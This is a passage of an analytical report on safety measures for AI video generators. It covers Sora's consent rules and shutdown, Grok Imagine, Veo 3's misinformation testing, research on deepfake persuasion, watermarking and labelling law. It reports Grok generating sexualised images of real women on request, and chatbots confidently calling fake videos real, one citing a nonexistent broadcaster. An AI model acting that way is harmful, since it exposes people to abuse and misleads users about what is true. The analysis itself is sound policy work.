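In March 2026, OpenAI extended Sora to let users turn photographs of family and friends into videos, provided they attested that they had the right to upload the photograph and that the people in it had consented (OpenAI, *Creating with Sora safely*, 2026).

A user's declaration that someone else agreed to an upload is much weaker evidence of consent than a character. The person depicted has to take part in a recording to create a character, whereas an abusive user can simply lie in a declaration. OpenAI partly made up for this by applying stricter filters to videos made from such photographs than to videos with characters, and stricter ones still if anyone in the picture looked young. Videos made from these photographs also always carried a watermark when shared. The filters limited what a user could make with a false declaration, but an ordinary-looking clip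 of a person somewhere she had never been could still do harm.

At the same time, character owners gained the option to switch on extra limits against embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. Visible marking seems to have become less uniform. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) had promised a visible watermark on all outputs at launch. The March document still says that every video has some visible signal, but it says the moving watermark appears on "many".

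Developers who used Sora 2 through its API faced tighter rules than users of the app. OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora* says that the API rejected input images with human faces and did not generate real people at all. Customers could apply for access to human characters. One likely reason is that OpenAI ran its identity check, permissions and reporting system only in its own app.

### Why Sora closed

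OpenAI published the new upload rules on 23 March 2026. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI would close the whole product. The app and website closed on 26 April, so uploads based on attested consent were in use for only about a month, too short a time to judge them. OpenAI's developer documentation confirms that the Sora 2 models and the API shut down on 24 September, as planned, with no direct replacement.

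The reported reasons are about resources. Axios wrote that Sora used a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it, and quoted OpenAI as saying that the research team would keep working on simulating the world for robotics. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI was shifting computing power to coding tools and business customers. None of these accounts gives safety as the reason.

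MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) argues that the likeness rules contributed to the app's decline by reducing interest in it. That is plausible, since the early videos that spread most widely often showed celebrities. But the article gives no usage figures from before and after the restrictions, and new apps often lose users once the novelty passes.

Sora may also return through another company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI is discussing access for a film-making start-up whose founders include Bill Peebles, Sora's former research lead. It is unclear whether the start-up would receive the model's weights. If it did, it would have to build almost all of the safeguards described here itself, because the prompt filter, the record of who had consented, the output checks and the internal search tools were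 all separate from the model.

### Looser rules: Grok Imagine

Grok Imagine, the image and video generator from Elon Musk's company xAI, launched in August 2025 with fewer restrictions and a "spicy" mode for suggestive material. A reporter for The Verge used that mode with a prompt about Taylor Swift that didn't mention nudity, and received a video of her topless. The following winter, users of X publicly asked Grok to redraw photographs of women in less clothing, and it often complied.

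In January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission each opened a formal investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok. The cases mainly concern edited photographs, not video, and opening an investigation does not establish that X broke the law. The same month, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

No common test compares the two products, so it is unknown how much more often Grok produced such material. Sora 2 refused photographs of people at launch and allowed them months later under stricter filters, while Grok accepted them from the start and added a restriction after the harm had become public. Uploaded photographs are the main route to sexual images of private people, because a generator usually can't reproduce their faces from a name. Sora 2's initial refusal therefore probably prevented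 more abuse than any small improvement in a classifier would have.

### What the law covers

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including computer-made forgeries that a reasonable viewer could not tell from genuine pictures. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to remove such material within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Sora app closed 23 days before this requirement took effect, but the requirement still applies to such videos made with Sora and posted on other platforms.

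New European Union bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The ban on intimate imagery covers only identifiable people who have not consented to it. Because the bans are amendments to a law on AI systems, they can affect a developer before anyone has published anything, whereas the American removal duty starts only after a victim has found the video and complained.

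Neither measure would have helped King's family or Cranston, because the videos at issue were not intimate. In the United States, such cases fall under the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial and some other uses of their identity. It is state law, and *Forgiveness Before Permission* points out that not every state has it. California gives heirs control for 70 years after a celebrity's death. Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR, in the article WBHM carried, that these differences could leave a company with little legal reason to act until someone complains. OpenAI's rule for living people was stricter than the law in many places, so OpenAI could relax it whenever it liked.

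### What consent can and cannot settle

Consent works best for a living adult who knows about the service, has proved who they are, and can see the videos others make of them. Sora's characters came close to meeting these conditions. Withdrawal was incomplete, because deleting a video from the app does not delete the copies people have downloaded. The optional limits on embarrassing scenes were a real improvement, because a person may be glad to let a friend use their face without wanting to appear in everything the friend thinks of.

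The dead cannot consent, and an estate's permission is not the same as consent. It protects the family's feelings and property, but relatives may disagree with each other or with what the person would have wanted. An estate might also veto a serious film that shows the person's faults. OpenAI gave King's estate the final word. A narrower rule could have blocked fabricated crimes and racist caricature while allowing a classroom reconstruction of a documented speech, but the filter would have had to interpret the meaning of a scene, which is much harder than recognising a famous face.

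Bystanders' consent is a problem mainly for uploads. A user who animates a family photograph taken on a crowded beach can ask her relatives for consent but not the strangers behind them, and she will probably tick the consent box anyway. A developer could blur or replace background faces before generation, which would protect most strangers without anyone having to find them.

Lookalikes are harder to filter, because resemblance is a matter of degree. A user can describe a celebrity's hair, glasses and voice without giving the name, and an invented character can resemble a real person by accident. Suppose a filter compares each generated face with photographs of one million people who have refused permission, and wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. An invented face would then match ten people on average. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but would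 miss more real people seen in profile or poor light, the same weakness that made face similarity an unreliable reward in Identity-GRPO.

Such a filter would also need facial data for everyone it protects, including people who want nothing to do with the service. It could recognise celebrities from public pictures, but private people would have to give a company their biometric data to stay out of its videos.

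A video can deceive viewers even when everyone shown in it has consented. For example, the skating sister and brother might both agree to appear in a video of a bank robbery that never took place, and a viewer could still mistake it for news.

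## Veo 3: realistic footage of events that did not happen

A fake video of a riot or ballot stuffing doesn't need to show anyone recognisable, so likeness rules like Sora's offer little protection against it. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, made such scenes much easier to produce because it generated sound with the video. A single prompt could produce the crowd, the chanting and a reporter talking over it.

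Google introduced a newer video model than Veo, Gemini Omni Flash, in May 2026, and says that Omni will replace Veo in the Gemini app. Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) announced the latest version on 5 November 2026. This version makes clips of up to 15 seconds and can edit existing footage in conversation, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026). Developers can still use Veo 3.1, which Google Cloud will support until at least 4 May 2027.

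### What Google tested

Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes safety work before, during and after training. Google filtered the training videos and used an automatic classifier to track policy violations as the model improved. The classifier assesses the caption and the video together, because each can be harmless alone but harmful in combination. A separate team then tested the model on prompts that the developers had never seen, covering misinformation, deepfakes, violence, hate and sexual material. Specialist testers also tried to provoke failures.

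To test for social bias, Google generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions, or 2,240 in all, and found a skew towards lighter skin when the prompt didn't mention race. Google's report is much vaguer about deception. Google says it found violations and fixed specific problems before launch, but gives no violation rate for misinformation or any other category. OpenAI's system card for Sora 2, by contrast, listed the share of unsafe videos its filters caught.

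In one group of tests, Google checked whether Veo 3 could depict invented radiological attacks, bombings and missile strikes that might circulate as real and cause panic. It concluded that Veo 3 modeled explosions and missile flight too poorly to meaningfully help anyone planning harm. Physical accuracy is a sensible test for instructional videos but a weak one for panic, because a frightened viewer watching a shaky clip of smoke over a city is unlikely to check whether the blast is physically accurate.

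Google also listed two weaknesses that made Veo 3 less useful for deception. The model made small errors that marked its videos as "clearly fake", and it tended towards cinematic footage with frequent cuts and dramatic angles. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) presents the model as a significant advance in realism that simulates physics convincingly. Both descriptions can be true of different clips, but developers were already working to remove the errors that Google cited as a safeguard.

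The documentation for later models adds little. For Veo 3.1 Lite, a cheaper version from April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reports no decline in safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists the kinds of tests performed but no results. It also reports that the model can change what people say in an existing video, which matters for fabricated news, and that Google withheld this ability while it studied how to release it safely.

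### Rules on people, and a missing category

Google's rules for developers depend partly on where the user is. According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, Veo 3 and 3.1 may generate adults but not children in the European Union, Britain, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* requires customers elsewhere to have the right setting or Google's approval to depict children. A separate filter rejects photorealistic depictions of prominent people.

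The remaining filter categories include violence, hate, sexual content, dangerous content and material belonging to third parties. None is named for deception. Google's usage policy forbids misinformation and misleading activities, which would cover passing off a fake riot as news. But that rule applies to how a person uses a video, and the filters mostly check its content.

A violence filter will catch some fabricated footage of unrest, but it would probably miss a fabricated scene of an election worker shredding ballots, because the scene contains no violence.

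### What reporters and users produced

Journalists made that scene for Time's *Google’s Veo 3 Can Make Deepfakes of Riots, Election Fraud, Conflict* (2025), along with others that showed a Pakistani crowd setting fire to a Hindu temple and Palestinians gratefully accepting American aid in Gaza. The clips contained visible mistakes, but experts told the magazine that they could still inflame a crisis if someone posted them with a misleading caption. Google replied that it had clear policies to protect users from harm. After the magazine's enquiry, it began adding a small visible watermark to Veo 3 videos, which had previously carried only an invisible one.

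Similar videos were already circulating. Al Jazeera's *Google’s AI video tool amplifies fears of an increase in misinformation* describes a TikTok clip of a supposed National Guard soldier in Los Angeles preparing to gas protesters, which the Guard had to debunk. Another video used CNN's graphics to report a burglary that never happened. The article argues that Google released Veo 3 before its safeguards were fully in place.

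OpenAI's Sora 2 has the same problem. In October 2025, the media-rating company NewsGuard asked it for videos of 20 false claims then in circulation, leaving out claims that directly involved named public officials. NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora* reports that the model produced videos for 16 of them, 11 at the first attempt. Most looked like news broadcasts with an invented presenter. Twenty claims are too few for a precise rate, but the test shows that a filter for famous faces doesn't block most of this kind of material.

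### Why the clip doesn't reveal the deception

Suppose a user asks for phone footage of people carrying ballot boxes out of the back door of a school at night. A film-maker might want it for a thriller, an election office for staff training, and a propagandist to post on polling day. All three could receive the same file, which becomes a lie only when the propagandist adds a caption naming a real town.

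404 Media's *Real footage combined with a AI slop about DC* describes a Veo video that spread in 2025, in which police clear a homeless camp in Washington while a voiceover narrates in the style of a newsreader. The narration was roughly accurate about what the police had done, but the pictures were invented. A reviewer who judged only the words would pass the video, and the pictures on their own look like an ordinary police operation. Al Jazeera describes another clip, made by an academic who was testing Veo, that shows J. K. Rowling's yacht sinking after an orca attack.

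The constrained objective from the discussion of SafeSora limits a harm score $h(c,x)$ for prompt $c$ and video $x$. Deception also depends on the use $u$ that somebody later makes of the video, which the developer doesn't know. At the moment of generation, the best available score is an average over possible uses:

$$\bar h(c,x)=\sum_u P(u\mid c,x)\,h(c,x,u)$$

The ballot-box clip might have a harm score of 5 when someone posts it as news and 0 otherwise. If 2% of such clips are posted as news, the average harm is 0.1, and a limit of 1 would allow the clip. If the share rises to 30% in the week of an election, the average becomes 1.5, which exceeds the limit, so a developer could tighten a filter for that week.

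Stricter filtering would also block more legitimate videos, as with Sora. Some prompts are more likely to be deceptive, such as those that ask for a real broadcaster's logo or a named polling station, and a filter can reasonably treat those more strictly. But a user can leave such details out and add them later with ordinary editing software.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo deepfaked himself* describes how the major platforms differ in their restrictions on depicting public figures and sensitive political scenes.

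### Does video make people believe more?

Researchers have tested the intuition behind special concern about video, that seeing is believing, by giving people the same claim in different forms. Their results are less alarming than the intuition suggests.

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, ran two experiments with 7,609 Americans, using 72 political and public-health clips. For each message, a participant watched the video, read a detailed transcript or received neither. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened when they saw it on video than when they read about it. Video had a much smaller effect on their attitudes and on what they intended to do. For those outcomes, the difference between video and text was no larger, and sometimes smaller, than the difference between text and no message.

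For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with an actor and industry partners to make fake videos of Senator Elizabeth Warren, and compared them with the same false scandals told in audio or text. More than 5,000 Americans took part. According to *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*, the video deceived 42% of viewers, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The videos made people think worse of Warren, but according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, other fake news and negative campaign advertisements had similar effects.

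A deception rate above 40% is concerning. It means false headlines are already effective, so video has less room to improve on them than many people expect.

*Seeing Is Believing* (Sundar, Molina and Cho, 2021) provides evidence on the other side. In the study, 180 people in India received three false stories as WhatsApp messages, in text, audio or video. Participants found the stories more credible as videos, especially if they weren't closely involved with the subject. The sample is small, but WhatsApp messages are closer to the way rumours spread than an American online survey is. Someone who knows little about a distant riot may be more like those less involved participants than like an American voter judging a well-known senator.

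None of these experiments used a current generator or a wholly invented public event. Barari and colleagues' videos predate Veo 3 by several years, and some viewers may have noticed flaws that today's systems would avoid. Viewers could also judge the scandal against years of impressions of Warren, which they couldn't do with an invented crowd. *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025) says evidence is scarce on how common and how persuasive deepfakes are. The experiments therefore give reason to expect small effects on political attitudes, but they can't rule out larger effects on belief in a breaking event, when there are few other reports to consult.

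### Recognising current video

Crowds were long a useful sign that a video was AI-generated. Michigan Public (2025), reporting on a singer's concert video with odd fingers and faces in the audience, quotes the artist kyt janae as explaining that a generator has to manage every person's independent movement, hair, clothes and phone. It also reports that Veo 3 and Sora 2 were already getting good at this.

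Runway, a company that sells a video generator, published a study in January 2026 in which it showed 1,043 people 20 short clips, some real and some generated, and asked which were real. Participants answered correctly about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and fewer than one in ten did clearly better than chance. Runway tested its own model, Gen-4.5, and had a commercial interest in the result, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

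*Video Reality Test* (2025) found that people did better. It uses close-up videos that people watch for soft sounds such as tapping or cutting, where picture and sound must match precisely. Human experts told real clips from generated ones 81% of the time. The best automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right only 56% of the time on clips from Veo 3.1 Fast. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because experts looking for faults in close-ups have an easier task than members of the public judging distant crowds.

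Both tests also told people that some of the clips were fake, a warning that people scrolling through a feed don't get. The Washington video had 146,000 views and a Veo watermark in the corner, but 404 Media's reporter had to scroll past many comments thanking the president and the officers before finding one that called it fake. Comments don't represent all viewers, and some people who recognise a fake move on without commenting.

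### When viewers know it is fake

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether warning people that a video is fake stops it from influencing them. They ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence, and some first read a warning that the video was fake. All then answered questions about whether the person was guilty.

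Most participants still relied on the confession after the warning, including people who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake. The samples are modest, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that their framing of the task may explain part of the result, since participants asked to judge guilt may feel obliged to use the only evidence they have. A video of one person confessing also differs from footage of a riot. Even so, viewers can understand a "made with AI" label and still be influenced by what they saw.

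### Spread and lost trust

How far a video spreads is weak evidence of how many people believe it. AAP's *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests* found fabricated protest clips on Instagram and Facebook, including one with a Veo mark in which demonstrators waving Israeli flags apologise to Iran. People may share such a clip because they believe it, because it suits their side, or to mock it. View counts don't show which of these motives is at work, and the experiments on belief don't measure sharing on real platforms.

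Distrust can also do harm when nobody is fooled. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here* describes an experiment in which 2,005 people saw one of three versions of a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Two versions were cut to deceive, and the third went on to reveal the trick. The deceptive versions didn't convince more people that Obama had said the words, but they left more people unsure, and those who were unsure tended to trust news on social media less.

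Politicians can benefit from doubt about whether footage is real by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, found that calling a real scandal fake can raise a politician's support, whichever side the politician is on. The tactic was less believable against video than against written reports, but that finding predates Veo 3. If viewers learn that they can't recognise fake footage, real footage's advantage over text should shrink, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

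So realistic video does increase the risks, but the evidence that it makes political persuasion more effective is weaker than the evidence that it leads people to believe particular events happened and to doubt genuine recordings. That doubt is especially difficult for safety policy because more prominent warnings about fakes may add to it.

### What a mark can prove

If viewers can't reliably tell whether a clip is real from how it looks or what it shows, they can check for a provenance signal like those on Sora's videos. Veo and Omni use SynthID, a hidden watermark. Google has also added checks for signed C2PA metadata to its verification tools (Techlusive, *Google introduces Gemini Omni Flash at I/O 2026*, 2026).

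| Signal | How it works | What it shows when present |
|---|---|---|
| Visible mark | A logo or notice in the picture | Someone says that a tool made the video. Anyone can read it, but anyone can also draw a copy. |
| Signed metadata | The tool attaches a record of the file's origin and signs it with a secret key | The holder of the key issued the record, and the signed content hasn't changed since. |
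| Hidden watermark | The generator makes slight changes that a matching detector can find | The video, or part of it, very probably passed through that company's tool. |

Provenance signals such as SynthID watermarks and camera signatures don't show whether an event happened. Omni can change the lighting in a genuine recording of a protest, and the result carries a SynthID watermark even though the protest was real. A camera's valid signature can show when the device recorded a riot, but someone can still present footage of last year's riot as this morning's.

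Detecting a hidden watermark also depends on a statistical test, which can give false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged one unmarked clip in 10,000, a platform that checked ten million genuine clips a day would label 1,000 of them as AI-made. Google's documents for Veo 3 and Gemini Omni Flash give no error rate for SynthID on video.

The absence of a mark proves even less. All three kinds can be lost, by accident or on purpose, and many generators add none. Suppose that 10% of the clips posted about a protest are generated and 60% of those still carry a detectable mark. The probability that an unmarked clip is generated is

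$$\frac{0.1\times0.4}{0.1\times0.4+0.9}\approx 4\%$$

so a negative check is mildly reassuring. If only one generated clip in ten still has its mark, the probability is 9%, barely below where it started. The value of checking therefore depends on how many companies take part. Business Standard's *Gemini Omni explained* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the voice company ElevenLabs will adopt SynthID, and that users can check for it in the Gemini app, Chrome and Google Search. This should help, but it doesn't reach generators whose developers choose not to take part, or open models from which users can remove the marking step.

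### Asking a chatbot

Many people who doubt a video will ask a chatbot about it. In January 2026, NewsGuard tested what happens when they do. Its analysts made 20 Sora videos of claims that they knew to be false and showed each chatbot every video with and without the visible mark. They asked whether the video was real and, separately, whether it was AI-generated. Each chatbot therefore gave 40 answers about the unmarked clips. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* gives the results:

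| Chatbot | Failed, without the mark | Failed, with the mark | Admitted that it can't reliably tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

ChatGPT's 92.5% is 37 of 40 answers, according to beSpacific's *AI Fools Itself*. Many of the wrong answers were confident. ChatGPT and Gemini both accepted as real a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old, and said news sources confirmed the event. Grok attributed one marked clip to "Sora News", a broadcaster that doesn't exist.

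All the videos in the test were fake, so a chatbot that called everything AI-generated would have scored perfectly. The results don't show how often the chatbots would reject genuine footage, which matters just as much for public trust. The chatbots relied mainly on the visible mark, which NewsGuard says also seemed to prompt them to search more thoroughly for the facts behind the video.

An OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated. In a quick test by The Decoder, ChatGPT wrongly reported that a clip had no signed metadata. Gemini recognised all five images that NewsGuard had made with Google's image generator, even without their visible marks, because it could check for the SynthID watermark. Google acknowledged that this worked only for its own content at the time. A detector built for a known watermark can thus succeed where a general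 model looking for visual oddities fails, but only on content from a company that uses that watermark.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as artificial. The marking methods must be as effective, reliable and robust as is technically feasible. Anyone who uses such a system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers places and events as well as people, so it includes fabricated footage of a riot in a real city.

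These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments adopted that summer gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty, but didn't postpone users' duty to disclose.

The disclosure duty is lighter for evidently creative, satirical or fictional work, which need only acknowledge the artificial content in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A thriller, for example, doesn't need a notice across every frame. The duty doesn't apply to people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, so someone who posts a fake video of a riot for his own amusement may fall outside it, although the generator's hidden mark should still be in the file.

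China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, involve the platforms more directly. A provider must put a visible notice on AI-generated video and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Users have to declare AI-generated content when they post it. Platforms check the metadata and sort videos into three categories: confirmed as generated if the label is there, possibly generated if only the user says so, and suspected if the platform detects signs of generation. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

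The graded labels are a sensible way to express uncertainty, and they don't depend entirely on the uploader's honesty. Their weakness is that a platform that suspects videos too readily will cast doubt on genuine recordings of events that somebody would prefer to deny. Both systems regulate a video's origin far more than its truth, which is probably as much as a labelling rule can do.

### Is realism itself the problem?

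Developers usually treat realism as an improvement. A reward model such as VideoReward gives higher scores to natural movement and correct anatomy, and rewards for physics and identity remove other errors. Viewers recognise fakes by these same errors. Google claimed that Veo 3's small mistakes marked its videos as fake, but its own quality objective was gradually removing those mistakes. In 2025, Google also cited frequent cuts as a reason for playing down the risk. By November 2026, according to Mediasat, Omni 1.2 produced far fewer unwanted jump cuts and handled long continuous camera moves, although it still struggled with fast sport and complex physics.

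Making generated video more realistic conflicts with preventing deception if visible faults are the safeguard. The conflict is much weaker if the safeguard is a hidden watermark, because a generator can make a more natural crowd without making the watermark harder to detect. Leaving faults in would also be a bad policy, because they would spoil every legitimate film, and anyone who wanted to deceive could soon use a competitor's model without them. Barari and colleagues' results suggest that the policy would also do little to stop false scandals, since people can spread them nearly as well with a headline.

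A developer who trains for realism should nonetheless stop relying on visible errors to protect viewers, and should test whether each new version deceives more of them. One way would be to show viewers a mix of real and generated news scenes, without telling them that any are fake, and measure how many of the generated scenes they believe before and after the quality tuning. A second group could see the same clips with their marks and labels. If belief in the generated scenes rises only in the first group, the marks and labels are making up for the lost errors. If it rises in both, the developer has made deception easier and has evidence for delaying the release or restricting the scenes that users can request.
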